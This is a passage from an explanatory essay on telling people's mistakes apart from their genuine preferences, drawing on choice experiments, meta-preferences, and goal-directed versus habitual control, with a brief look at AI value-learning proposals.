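Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. People who had picked the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the difference, but people still left most of their violations uncorrected, even for one of the two rules they seem to take most seriously.

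Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they have broken a complicated rule, even with an explanation in front of them. Subjects most often left conflicts alone when the rule was independence, branch independence or dominance, all of which involved mixing one gamble with another in the diagrams. If so, a person who keeps a choice after seeing the conflict may have thought it over and stood by it, or may not have understood what was wrong. Tiredness may also have contributed, since in a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost a dollar, subjects left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

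### Having a reason to break the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects simple, attractive rules alongside absurd control rules, and nothing on the screen suggested why a sensible person might break the attractive ones. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues left out the control rules and displayed the gambles so that subjects could see what they would miss by choosing wrongly.

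One of their examples has three gambles whose payments depend on the same draw. The columns have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%:

X: €24, €5, €5
Y: €14, €14, €3
Z: €9, €9, €9.

Someone who dreads regret may choose Y over X, because X could leave him with €5 when he might have had €14. He may also choose Z over Y, because Y could leave him with €3 instead of €9, and yet choose X over Z, because Z could leave him with €9 instead of €24. In a 1991 experiment with the same gambles at half the amounts, in pounds, 21 of 100 subjects made this circle of choices. This doesn't prove that they dreaded regret, because changing moods could produce the same circle. If each subject's mood varied like the passenger's, and he chose once from each pair in whatever mood he was in, the circle would appear (2/3)³ of the time, or about 30%.

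Herweg and colleagues tested 237 subjects in Bonn on four rules: transitivity, dominance, branch independence, and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two gambles alike if they have the same prizes and probabilities. Subjects could revise everything, including choices that broke no rule and choices that broke a rule they had never picked. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the subject changed her choices to fit the rule and endorsed it at the end, and intentional if she kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it. By this standard, "roughly 70%" of violations were intentional.

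The 70% figure covers only the clear cases. Each subject faced four rules, which gives 948 combinations of subject and rule. In 380 of these, the subject broke the rule at first. Of the 380 violations, 167 (44%) were intentional and 73 (19%) were mistakes, so 70% of these 240 clear cases were intentional. The other 140 violations (37%) fitted neither description, for instance because the subject endorsed a rule and went on breaking it.

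The result also depends on whom we count. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had picked a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, from 73% to 43% in the case of transitivity. This restriction makes sense if we want to know whether people who accept a rule regard their violations as mistakes. But to find out how many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards, we have to include people who never accepted the rule, because they don't fail by their own standards when they break it.

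Whether people choose a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative depends heavily on how the two are displayed. In one problem, both gambles gave a 20% chance of €30, but one gave a 42% chance of €9 and the other 38%. Across two such problems, 52% of subjects took the worse gamble at least once when the display showed which payments from the two gambles went together. In a separate group of 112 people who saw each gamble's prizes listed in order, nobody did. Many of the worse choices were probably failures to add up the chances. But the list also hides what a person would have won with the other gamble, so it removes the reason for regret as well as the difficulty of adding.

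If regret does explain why people keep their choices, they can accept transitivity and still reject the experimenter's assumption that only the money matters to them. Getting €5 after turning down €14 may be worse for them than simply getting €5, and if we count these as different outcomes, their choices are no more circular than Maurice's.

### Pressure to be consistent

A subject who sees two of her answers side by side may guess that the researcher wants them to match. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, measured part of this effect. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make the same hypothetical choices about investing for retirement in several forms, then invited them to reconsider. About half of the invitations concerned answers that already agreed. The 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later revised their answers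 46% of the time when the answers conflicted and 1.9% of the time when they agreed.

People clearly don't change their answers just because someone asks them to reconsider. But only people whose answers didn't match had a hint that something was wrong, so we can't tell from the comparison how many of them were responding to that hint.

By the end of the second session, the rate of inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. The rate of circles had fallen further, from 38.1% to 5.3%, but Benjamin and colleagues dealt with circles by inviting students to rank the options. A ranking can't contain a circle, so students could keep one only by declining to rank.

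One kind of inconsistency didn't decline after students saw the conflict in their choices. They sometimes chose differently when the screen also showed, greyed out, what could have happened to their investments but hadn't. Expected utility theory treats those lost possibilities as irrelevant. That the students kept responding to them is some evidence that they weren't simply trying to please, because a student who wanted to look consistent could have done so here too. The passenger also cares about lost possibilities if he minds which city he turned down.

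In all these studies, a person can make his choices consistent without finding out what he wanted. The passenger can break his circle of preferences with any of three equally small changes. A researcher would record a corrected mistake whichever he chose, even if he picked one at random to get the task over with. It would be better evidence of what he wanted if he made the same change a month later, without being reminded of the first.

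He might also give up the rule. Transitivity sounds reasonable when the options are coloured circles, but he may decide that it shouldn't apply to afternoons out. Nielsen and Rehbeck count this as a mistake about the rule. Or he may keep both the rule and his choices, treating the rule as good general advice and this afternoon as an exception, as most people do with advice about drinking. His standards then include both the rule and his exceptions to it, so we can't use them to judge whether he has gone wrong.

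### Preferences about preferences

A person who asks for a rule to govern her choices has a preference about her own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such preferences well known in 1971 with an example of two addicts, one who hates his craving and one who is glad of it. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that any goal fits any behaviour, has proposed using such preferences, which he calls meta-preferences, to decide what counts as a bias.

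Armstrong's example is a man who wants a certain amount of company in an average week, so he seeks people out on some evenings and avoids them on others. We could classify this wish in three ways. It could be an error, because he should either want company or not want it. In that case, we should replace the wish with one of those simpler ones or delete it. It could be a genuine preference for keeping the weekly average within a range. Or it could be a side effect of something else he wants, such as feeling connected to others, in which case company is only a means.

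Each classification goes wrong if we apply it to every wish. If we treat every complicated wish as an error, he ends up with no preferences. If we treat every wish as genuine, we count every bias, mood swing and quirk as something he really wants. If we treat every wish as a means to some simple feeling, we could satisfy him with television, virtual friends or a drug that made him feel sociable. Similarly, we could tell the passenger to settle on a city, accept that he loves going round in taxis, or decide that he only wants to feel calm and give him a sedative.

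Armstrong argues that we can't use consistency to choose between these classifications, because we call a wish inconsistent only after deciding which of the person's other wishes are genuine. He would ask what the person thinks of the wish. His own favourite film changes with his mood, but he doesn't count this as a bias, because he wouldn't want to lose his changes of mood. He would like more control over his moods, though, and would happily be rid of some of the worst ones, so he regards part of the variation as his own taste and part as a nuisance.

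Relying on people's own judgment of their choices fits the experiments better than a fixed list of rules does. Two subjects may both keep choosing Y over X, but one says she is right to care about regret, while the other is annoyed with herself for dreading it. We would correct only the second, without having to decide whether regret is rational.

Still, people may misreport these preferences more than ordinary ones. If Simler and Hanson are right that people hide their motives from themselves, a man who says he wishes he cared less about status may say so because it makes a good impression. His actions are better evidence. If he refuses a chance to care less, even though taking it would have no downside for him and nobody would know, he probably didn't mean it.

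### When higher-order preferences conflict

The experiments also suggest that people's views about rules can be as unsettled as their choices. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 82% of subjects picked branch independence, but only 40% did in Bonn, where the wording was more precise and no absurd rules were listed beside it. In the French replication, 78% picked independence of irrelevant alternatives and 51% picked its opposite, so at least 29% picked both. Only 12% had picked the opposite in the original experiment. Both the subjects and the questions differed between these studies, so we can't say how much of the difference was due to the wording. But an observer who used these answers to identify mistakes would have reached different conclusions in each place.

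People can sometimes settle such conflicts themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave subjects who had picked both a rule and its opposite a chance to drop either. In 70% of cases they dropped just one, which was the opposite rule about nine times out of ten. These were easy cases, because hardly anyone defends the opposite rules after seeing what those rules do.

Joe in the cafeteria is a harder case, because he wants to keep his resolutions but also not to be a slave to them. We could ask which of these wishes he would rather have, but that helps only if his answers to this higher-level question are more stable, and they may not be. Frankfurt's unwilling addict raises the same problem as the smoker who resolves to quit, because we would need a reason to give his wish to be rid of the craving more authority than the craving itself.

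Benjamin and colleagues explicitly assume that choices people have reconsidered are closer to what they would want if they had thought everything through and made no errors. This is plausible when someone has misread a sign or failed to add up some probabilities. But behaviour can't establish it, since the taxi-hater would also ask for more taxis on reflection. Anyone who trusts a person's second thoughts, including that person, has to assume that he is aiming at what he wants when he reconsiders.

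Accepting this settles some cases and leaves others open. Suppose we ask the passenger at breakfast whether he would like to lose his taste for going round in taxis, and he says yes. Later, in the back of a taxi, we remind him of that answer and ask again, and he says no. If he laughs and admits that he always says that in taxis, he has told us to trust his breakfast answer. If he says that at breakfast he forgets how much he enjoys the rides, he has told us to trust his taxi answer. But if he says each of these things in turn, depending on where we ask, we have no further standard of his own by which to call the rides a mistake.

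## Whether the brain separates goals from habits

The passenger's breakfast answer and his taxi answer might come from different parts of his brain. If one part plans how to get what he wants and another repeats what he usually does, we could infer his goals from the planning part and attribute the rides to the other. Many psychologists and neuroscientists divide behaviour into goal-directed actions and habits, and they have a test for telling them apart.

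### Making a reward unwanted

In a 1981 study, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed some rats pellets away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. They repeated this until those rats came to dislike the pellets. Finally, they gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

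Psychologists call this an outcome devaluation test. The test must omit the pellets, because a rat that got a disgusting pellet after pressing the lever could learn from that to stop. Without pellets, a rat has a reason to press less than the others only if it knows that the lever produces pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. If it presses less, psychologists call its pressing goal-directed.

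Rats with more practice tend to fail the test. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 they pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. The usual explanation is that the sight of the lever now triggered pressing directly, whether or not the rats still liked the food. Psychologists call such an action a habit.

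Brain damage can remove either goal-directed or habitual control and spare the other. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged either the prelimbic or the neighbouring infralimbic area of the frontal cortex in rats. Rats with prelimbic damage kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, even after little practice, while those with infralimbic damage pressed less for it even after long practice. Other researchers found a similar pair of areas in the striatum, deeper in the brain. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) gives the human counterparts of these striatal areas as the caudate nucleus, for goal-directed action, and the putamen, for habits.

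These injuries are strong evidence that rats' brains have separate mechanisms for goals and habits, and that the division is more than an observer's way of sorting what rats do.

### Looking ahead and repeating what paid off

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described the two kinds of control mathematically. A model-based learner searches for the best action using a model of what each action leads to and how good the result is. A model-free learner stores one number for each action, which reflects how much reward the action has brought, and takes the action with the highest number.

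Suppose the passenger can take a taxi home over the bridge, which is quick and worth 10 to him, or by the southern road, which is slow and worth 6. One morning he hears on the radio that the bridge has closed, so a ride towards it is now worth 0. If he is a model-based learner, he works out that only the southern road will get him home, and takes it that day.

If he is a model-free learner, his number for the bridge is still 10, because he hasn't yet had a bad ride. After each ride he corrects the number by, say, a fifth of his surprise:

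new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value).

One wasted ride lowers it from 10 to 8, a second to 6.4 and a third to about 5.1. So he goes to the barrier three times before trying the southern road.

The model-free and model-based passengers both want to get home quickly. But the model-free passenger relies on the number 10, which doesn't include the reason the bridge was good, so news about the bridge or his home can't change it. If he moved out, the number would still be 10, and he would fail a devaluation test, as the well-practised rats did. *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (2026) makes a similar point about real travellers, whose habitual trips become detached from their original purpose and may no longer be the best ones when traffic conditions change.

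Searching through possibilities takes effort, and errors build up in a long search. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but after long practice in a stable environment the stored numbers are accurate and take almost no effort to look up. This would explain why practice turned the rats' pressing into a habit.

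Some methods fall between habit and full planning. The passenger might store where each road usually leads but work out each time how much he wants to be there. He would then adjust at once if he stopped wanting to go home, but slowly if a road closed. People in two experiments showed signs of this, adjusting more easily to changed rewards than to changed routes. Someone can therefore pass a devaluation test without planning in full.

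### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide motivation differently. They use "wanting" for an urge triggered by a reward or a reminder of it, and "liking" for the pleasure of getting the reward. They argue that the two depend on different brain processes, and that the chemical dopamine drives "wanting".

Rats can't report pleasure, but they lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. For *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Rats with such damage will starve beside a bowl of food unless someone feeds them. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats showed the usual signs of pleasure. They could also learn to dislike a taste that had come before an illness. In later research, mice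 with a mutation that gave them extra dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than ordinary mice, but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

Some evidence points to the same separation in people. Lowering cocaine users' dopamine reduces their craving but not their high. In a small experiment published in 1991, men with a history of heroin addiction worked for morphine injections even at a dose so low that they reported no effect, but they wouldn't work for a placebo. Robinson and Berridge think repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to drugs and to reminders of them, so an addict can want a drug more while enjoying it less. Unlike Becker and Murphy's rational addict, he may take a drug he doesn't expect to benefit from.

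Another theory is that addiction is a habit. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes Robbins and Everitt's proposal that drug use becomes less goal-directed until cues alone trigger it. This could explain a smoker who lights up without noticing. It is less convincing for someone who crosses a city and invents a new story to borrow money for heroin, because he is clearly planning. An intense urge explains his behaviour better, which means that people can plan to satisfy a craving as well as to pursue a considered goal.

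### Training people to have habits

If human habits work like those of rats, people should also keep working for unwanted rewards after long training. Elizabeth Tricomi and two colleagues reported in 2009 that they do. They trained people to press keys for M&Ms and corn chips, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but people who had trained for three days kept pressing as before.

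De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In one, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. After the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, presses for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal did not reliably keep pressing for the disconnected wrist more than those who had practised twice.

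Another experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and gave some people 96 practice trials per signal. In a third, 43 people earned coins, some of which lost their value in a pretend stock market crash. The researchers compared signals people had practised 32 times with signals they had practised 160 times. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. The New Yorkers who trained for three days pressed 8,642 times on average, and those who trained for one day pressed 1,897 times. After eating too much of one snack, both groups cut their pressing for it by similar amounts.

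De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Some people in every experiment kept responding for things they supposedly no longer wanted, and three days may be too short to form a habit. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. They also cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than other people did, even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone app to train people in daily life, and did find that longer training produced more habitual behaviour.

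People may also have habits that they usually manage to suppress. Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key to press for each of four symbols, then changed the correct key for two of them. People who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than people who had practised once, but only when they had very little time to respond.

### When an apparent habit is a goal

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they found that most people kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day of training. Both teams suggested that habits had already formed by then, so the extra days of training had no further effect.

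*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned, so someone who felt full could collect M&Ms for later. People might also have pressed because they were bored. This reasoning is the same as in the taxi-lover's defence.

To rule out such motives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They trained 107 students to earn two kinds of reward, then announced that one of them would now cost money. The amount of training again had no reliable effect on how far students adjusted, and two thirds of them pressed much less for the costly outcome. Those who adjusted less tended to rate that outcome more favourably, with a correlation of 0.32 between adjusting and preferring the other outcome. Some of them had apparently misunderstood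 the announcement. The researchers found similar but weaker correlations in the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments, of 0.20 and 0.28. The statistical method for spotting habits had also picked out some students who never pressed for the outcome once it cost money, because they had pressed so little during training that they had almost nothing to cut.

Correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained, so some of the persistence could still be habit. People may also think harder about what they are doing after an announcement about money than after eating their fill. But the study shows that the devaluation test works only if the person no longer wants the reward. Researchers have to check this for each person, because average liking for a snack can fall even when many people like it as much as before.

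### Two systems or a continuum

Even a person who really no longer wants the reward may keep pressing, either because his habits are strong or because his planning is weak. De Wit and colleagues discuss people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who do badly on these tests. In one study, their failures were associated with poor knowledge of which action produced which reward, and not with how well they had learned the responses. This suggests weak planning, although researchers had often described the problem as an excess of habit.

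In 2011, Daw and other colleagues designed a task meant to measure the two separately. A person chooses left or right. Choosing left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and choosing right does the reverse. On the coloured screen he makes another choice, which may win a reward. Suppose he chooses left, reaches blue by luck and wins. A model-free learner will be more inclined to choose left again, because that choice led to a win. A model-based learner will switch to right, because right is more likely to lead back to blue. In most studies people seem to do a mixture of the two.

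Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that the mixture largely disappeared when they explained the task better. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how puzzling results from an earlier version led them to conclude that people had misunderstood it. They then replaced the abstract symbols with a story that gave physical reasons for what happened. They also showed with simulations that a learner who plans with a mistaken picture of the task can look partly model-free. For instance, someone who wrongly thinks the routes have just changed may choose left again because he now expects it to lead to blue.

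The samples were small. According to their 2018 poster, 21 people heard a story about a magic carpet and 24 heard one about a spaceship. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 59 people, they again found a mixture, despite the detailed instructions. Simulations have also shown the opposite confusion, in which model-free learners with clever shortcuts look like planners. The task is evidently a poor guide to which method someone is using.

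Model-free scores may not measure habits. De Wit and colleagues report that people who score as more model-based do better on devaluation tests, but that model-free scores don't predict who fails them. In the phone-app experiment, people with higher model-free scores were more goal-directed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent theories tie habits to repetition instead of reward. On such a theory, the passenger keeps heading for the closed bridge because he has gone that way so often, regardless of how good the rides were.

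An experiment by Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, supports a role for repetition. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press a key whenever a target appeared. In half the blocks, the targets followed a repeating twelve-position sequence that nobody had told them about. Sometimes two targets appeared together, one with an 80% chance of a reward and one with 20%, and either could be the next step in the sequence. A model in which the habit strengthened with each repetition predicted people's choices better than one in which its strength stayed constant. People also held the habit back when it led to the worse target and used it when it led to the better one.

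Wagner and colleagues report that recent work finds goal-directed and habitual control "neurally intertwined rather than cleanly separable". Other recent work emphasizes their separation. *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* (2025) cites evidence that both processes can be present at once and independent of each other. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, report that activity within this single region differs between the two kinds of control. This difference is compatible with either two systems or one system that works differently on different occasions.

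The two-system and continuum views are partly compatible, because two distinct processes could contribute to an action in any proportion. The injured rats are good evidence that the processes are distinct, while most human experiments measure only their combined effect. The evidence therefore favours processes that are partly separate and constantly interact, so we can't expect to classify every taxi ride as either goal-directed or habitual.

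### Whether planning reveals what a person really wants

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI research organisation called the Singularity Institute, suggested in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* that the brain's planning system might contain something like a utility function, hidden by the other systems that also influence our choices. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser was interested because this would be easier if each person already had consistent goals somewhere in the brain.

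Muehlhauser took his account of the brain from Dayan, who adds a third system to the model-based and model-free ones. This Pavlovian system makes animals approach pleasant things and withdraw from unpleasant ones, even when doing so keeps them from getting what they want. In one experiment, chicks kept running toward food that moved away as they approached, though it would have moved closer if they had backed away. Similarly, three-year-olds who have to point at the tray of treats they won't get often point at the fuller one, although they understand the rule.

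Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might accept the planning system's values as his own and reject what the other two systems contribute. He admitted that nobody knew whether the planning system used a coherent utility function. Yudkowsky distrusted such a convenient answer, and imagined someone pointing out that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" A reader wrote that the part of his mind that does arithmetic would kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that what held him back felt like plain aversion. If that aversion is Pavlovian, discarding the Pavlovian system would discard one of his moral convictions.

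In the bridge example, the planning system could work out which road led home, but we had to specify that getting home was worth 10. Rats seem to learn such values partly from experience. In one experiment, rats learned to work for a sweet drink when very thirsty and were then tested when less thirsty. They worked less only if they had already tried the drink when less thirsty and found it less appealing. The planning system can therefore also rely on an outdated value, and pursue it very efficiently.

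A third reader pointed out that a method of maximising utility isn't a utility function, so finding two methods in the brain doesn't show how many sets of goals a person has. For example, the model-free passenger at the barrier and the model-based passenger on the southern road have the same goal.

Habits can also serve a person's goals better than planning does. Suppose an alcoholic resolves to stop drinking and walks home by a street with no bars until the route becomes a habit, which helps him keep his resolution. One evening he plans a detour past a bar, along with an excuse for being late, to satisfy a craving that he disowns. If we took his real goals from the planning system, we would count drinking as one of them.

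Wanting and liking don't identify a person's real goals either. One of Muehlhauser's readers worried that our plans might produce a world "we desire today but won't enjoy tomorrow". Another imagined Kelly, who craves a pickle milkshake that she would find disgusting. We could warn her, remove the craving or alter her sense of taste so that she enjoys it. A brain scan might show a strong urge and predict no pleasure, but we couldn't use it to determine which of these changes she would thank us for. People also pursue things they neither crave nor enjoy, such as paying off a dead parent's debts.

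The division is more useful for finding particular mistakes. When the passenger rides to the barrier a third time, we can explain the ride as a habit he formed because the bridge used to get him home. If getting home is still all he wants from the ride, then the ride is a mistake by his own standards, but we can't learn from brain data alone whether that is all he wants.

### The passenger takes the test

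To give the passenger a devaluation test, we have to guess what reward he is after. If we think it is San Jose, we can make him stop wanting to go there, perhaps by having the sister he visits move away. If we think it is the rides, we can drive him around until he is tired of taxis. We then put him at the taxi rank and count how often he waves at drivers. None of them stops, so he can't learn anything from a new ride.

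If he waves less when he no longer wants to go to San Jose, but as much as ever when he is tired of taxis, he was probably riding to get to San Jose. If the reverse is true, he was probably riding for pleasure. If he waves as much as ever in both cases, habit is a likely explanation, but he may have a goal we haven't thought of, such as the company of one of the drivers. He may also expect to enjoy taxis again tomorrow. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe smokers who kept working for cigarettes after they had smoked their fill, because they knew they would soon want more.

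The best check is to offer him what he seems to want. If a driver stops and offers him a free ride anywhere, and he refuses but then waves at the next taxi, it is hard to believe he wants a ride. We could also see whether he waves less when he has time to think, as people did with Hardwick's keys.

But if his preferences among the cities are circular, he can pass the test easily. Once he dislikes San Jose, he will go as far as Berkeley and stay there, because Berkeley is now better than either alternative. By the psychologists' definition, all his earlier rides were goal-directed, because each time he got into a taxi, he knew where it was going and wanted to be there.
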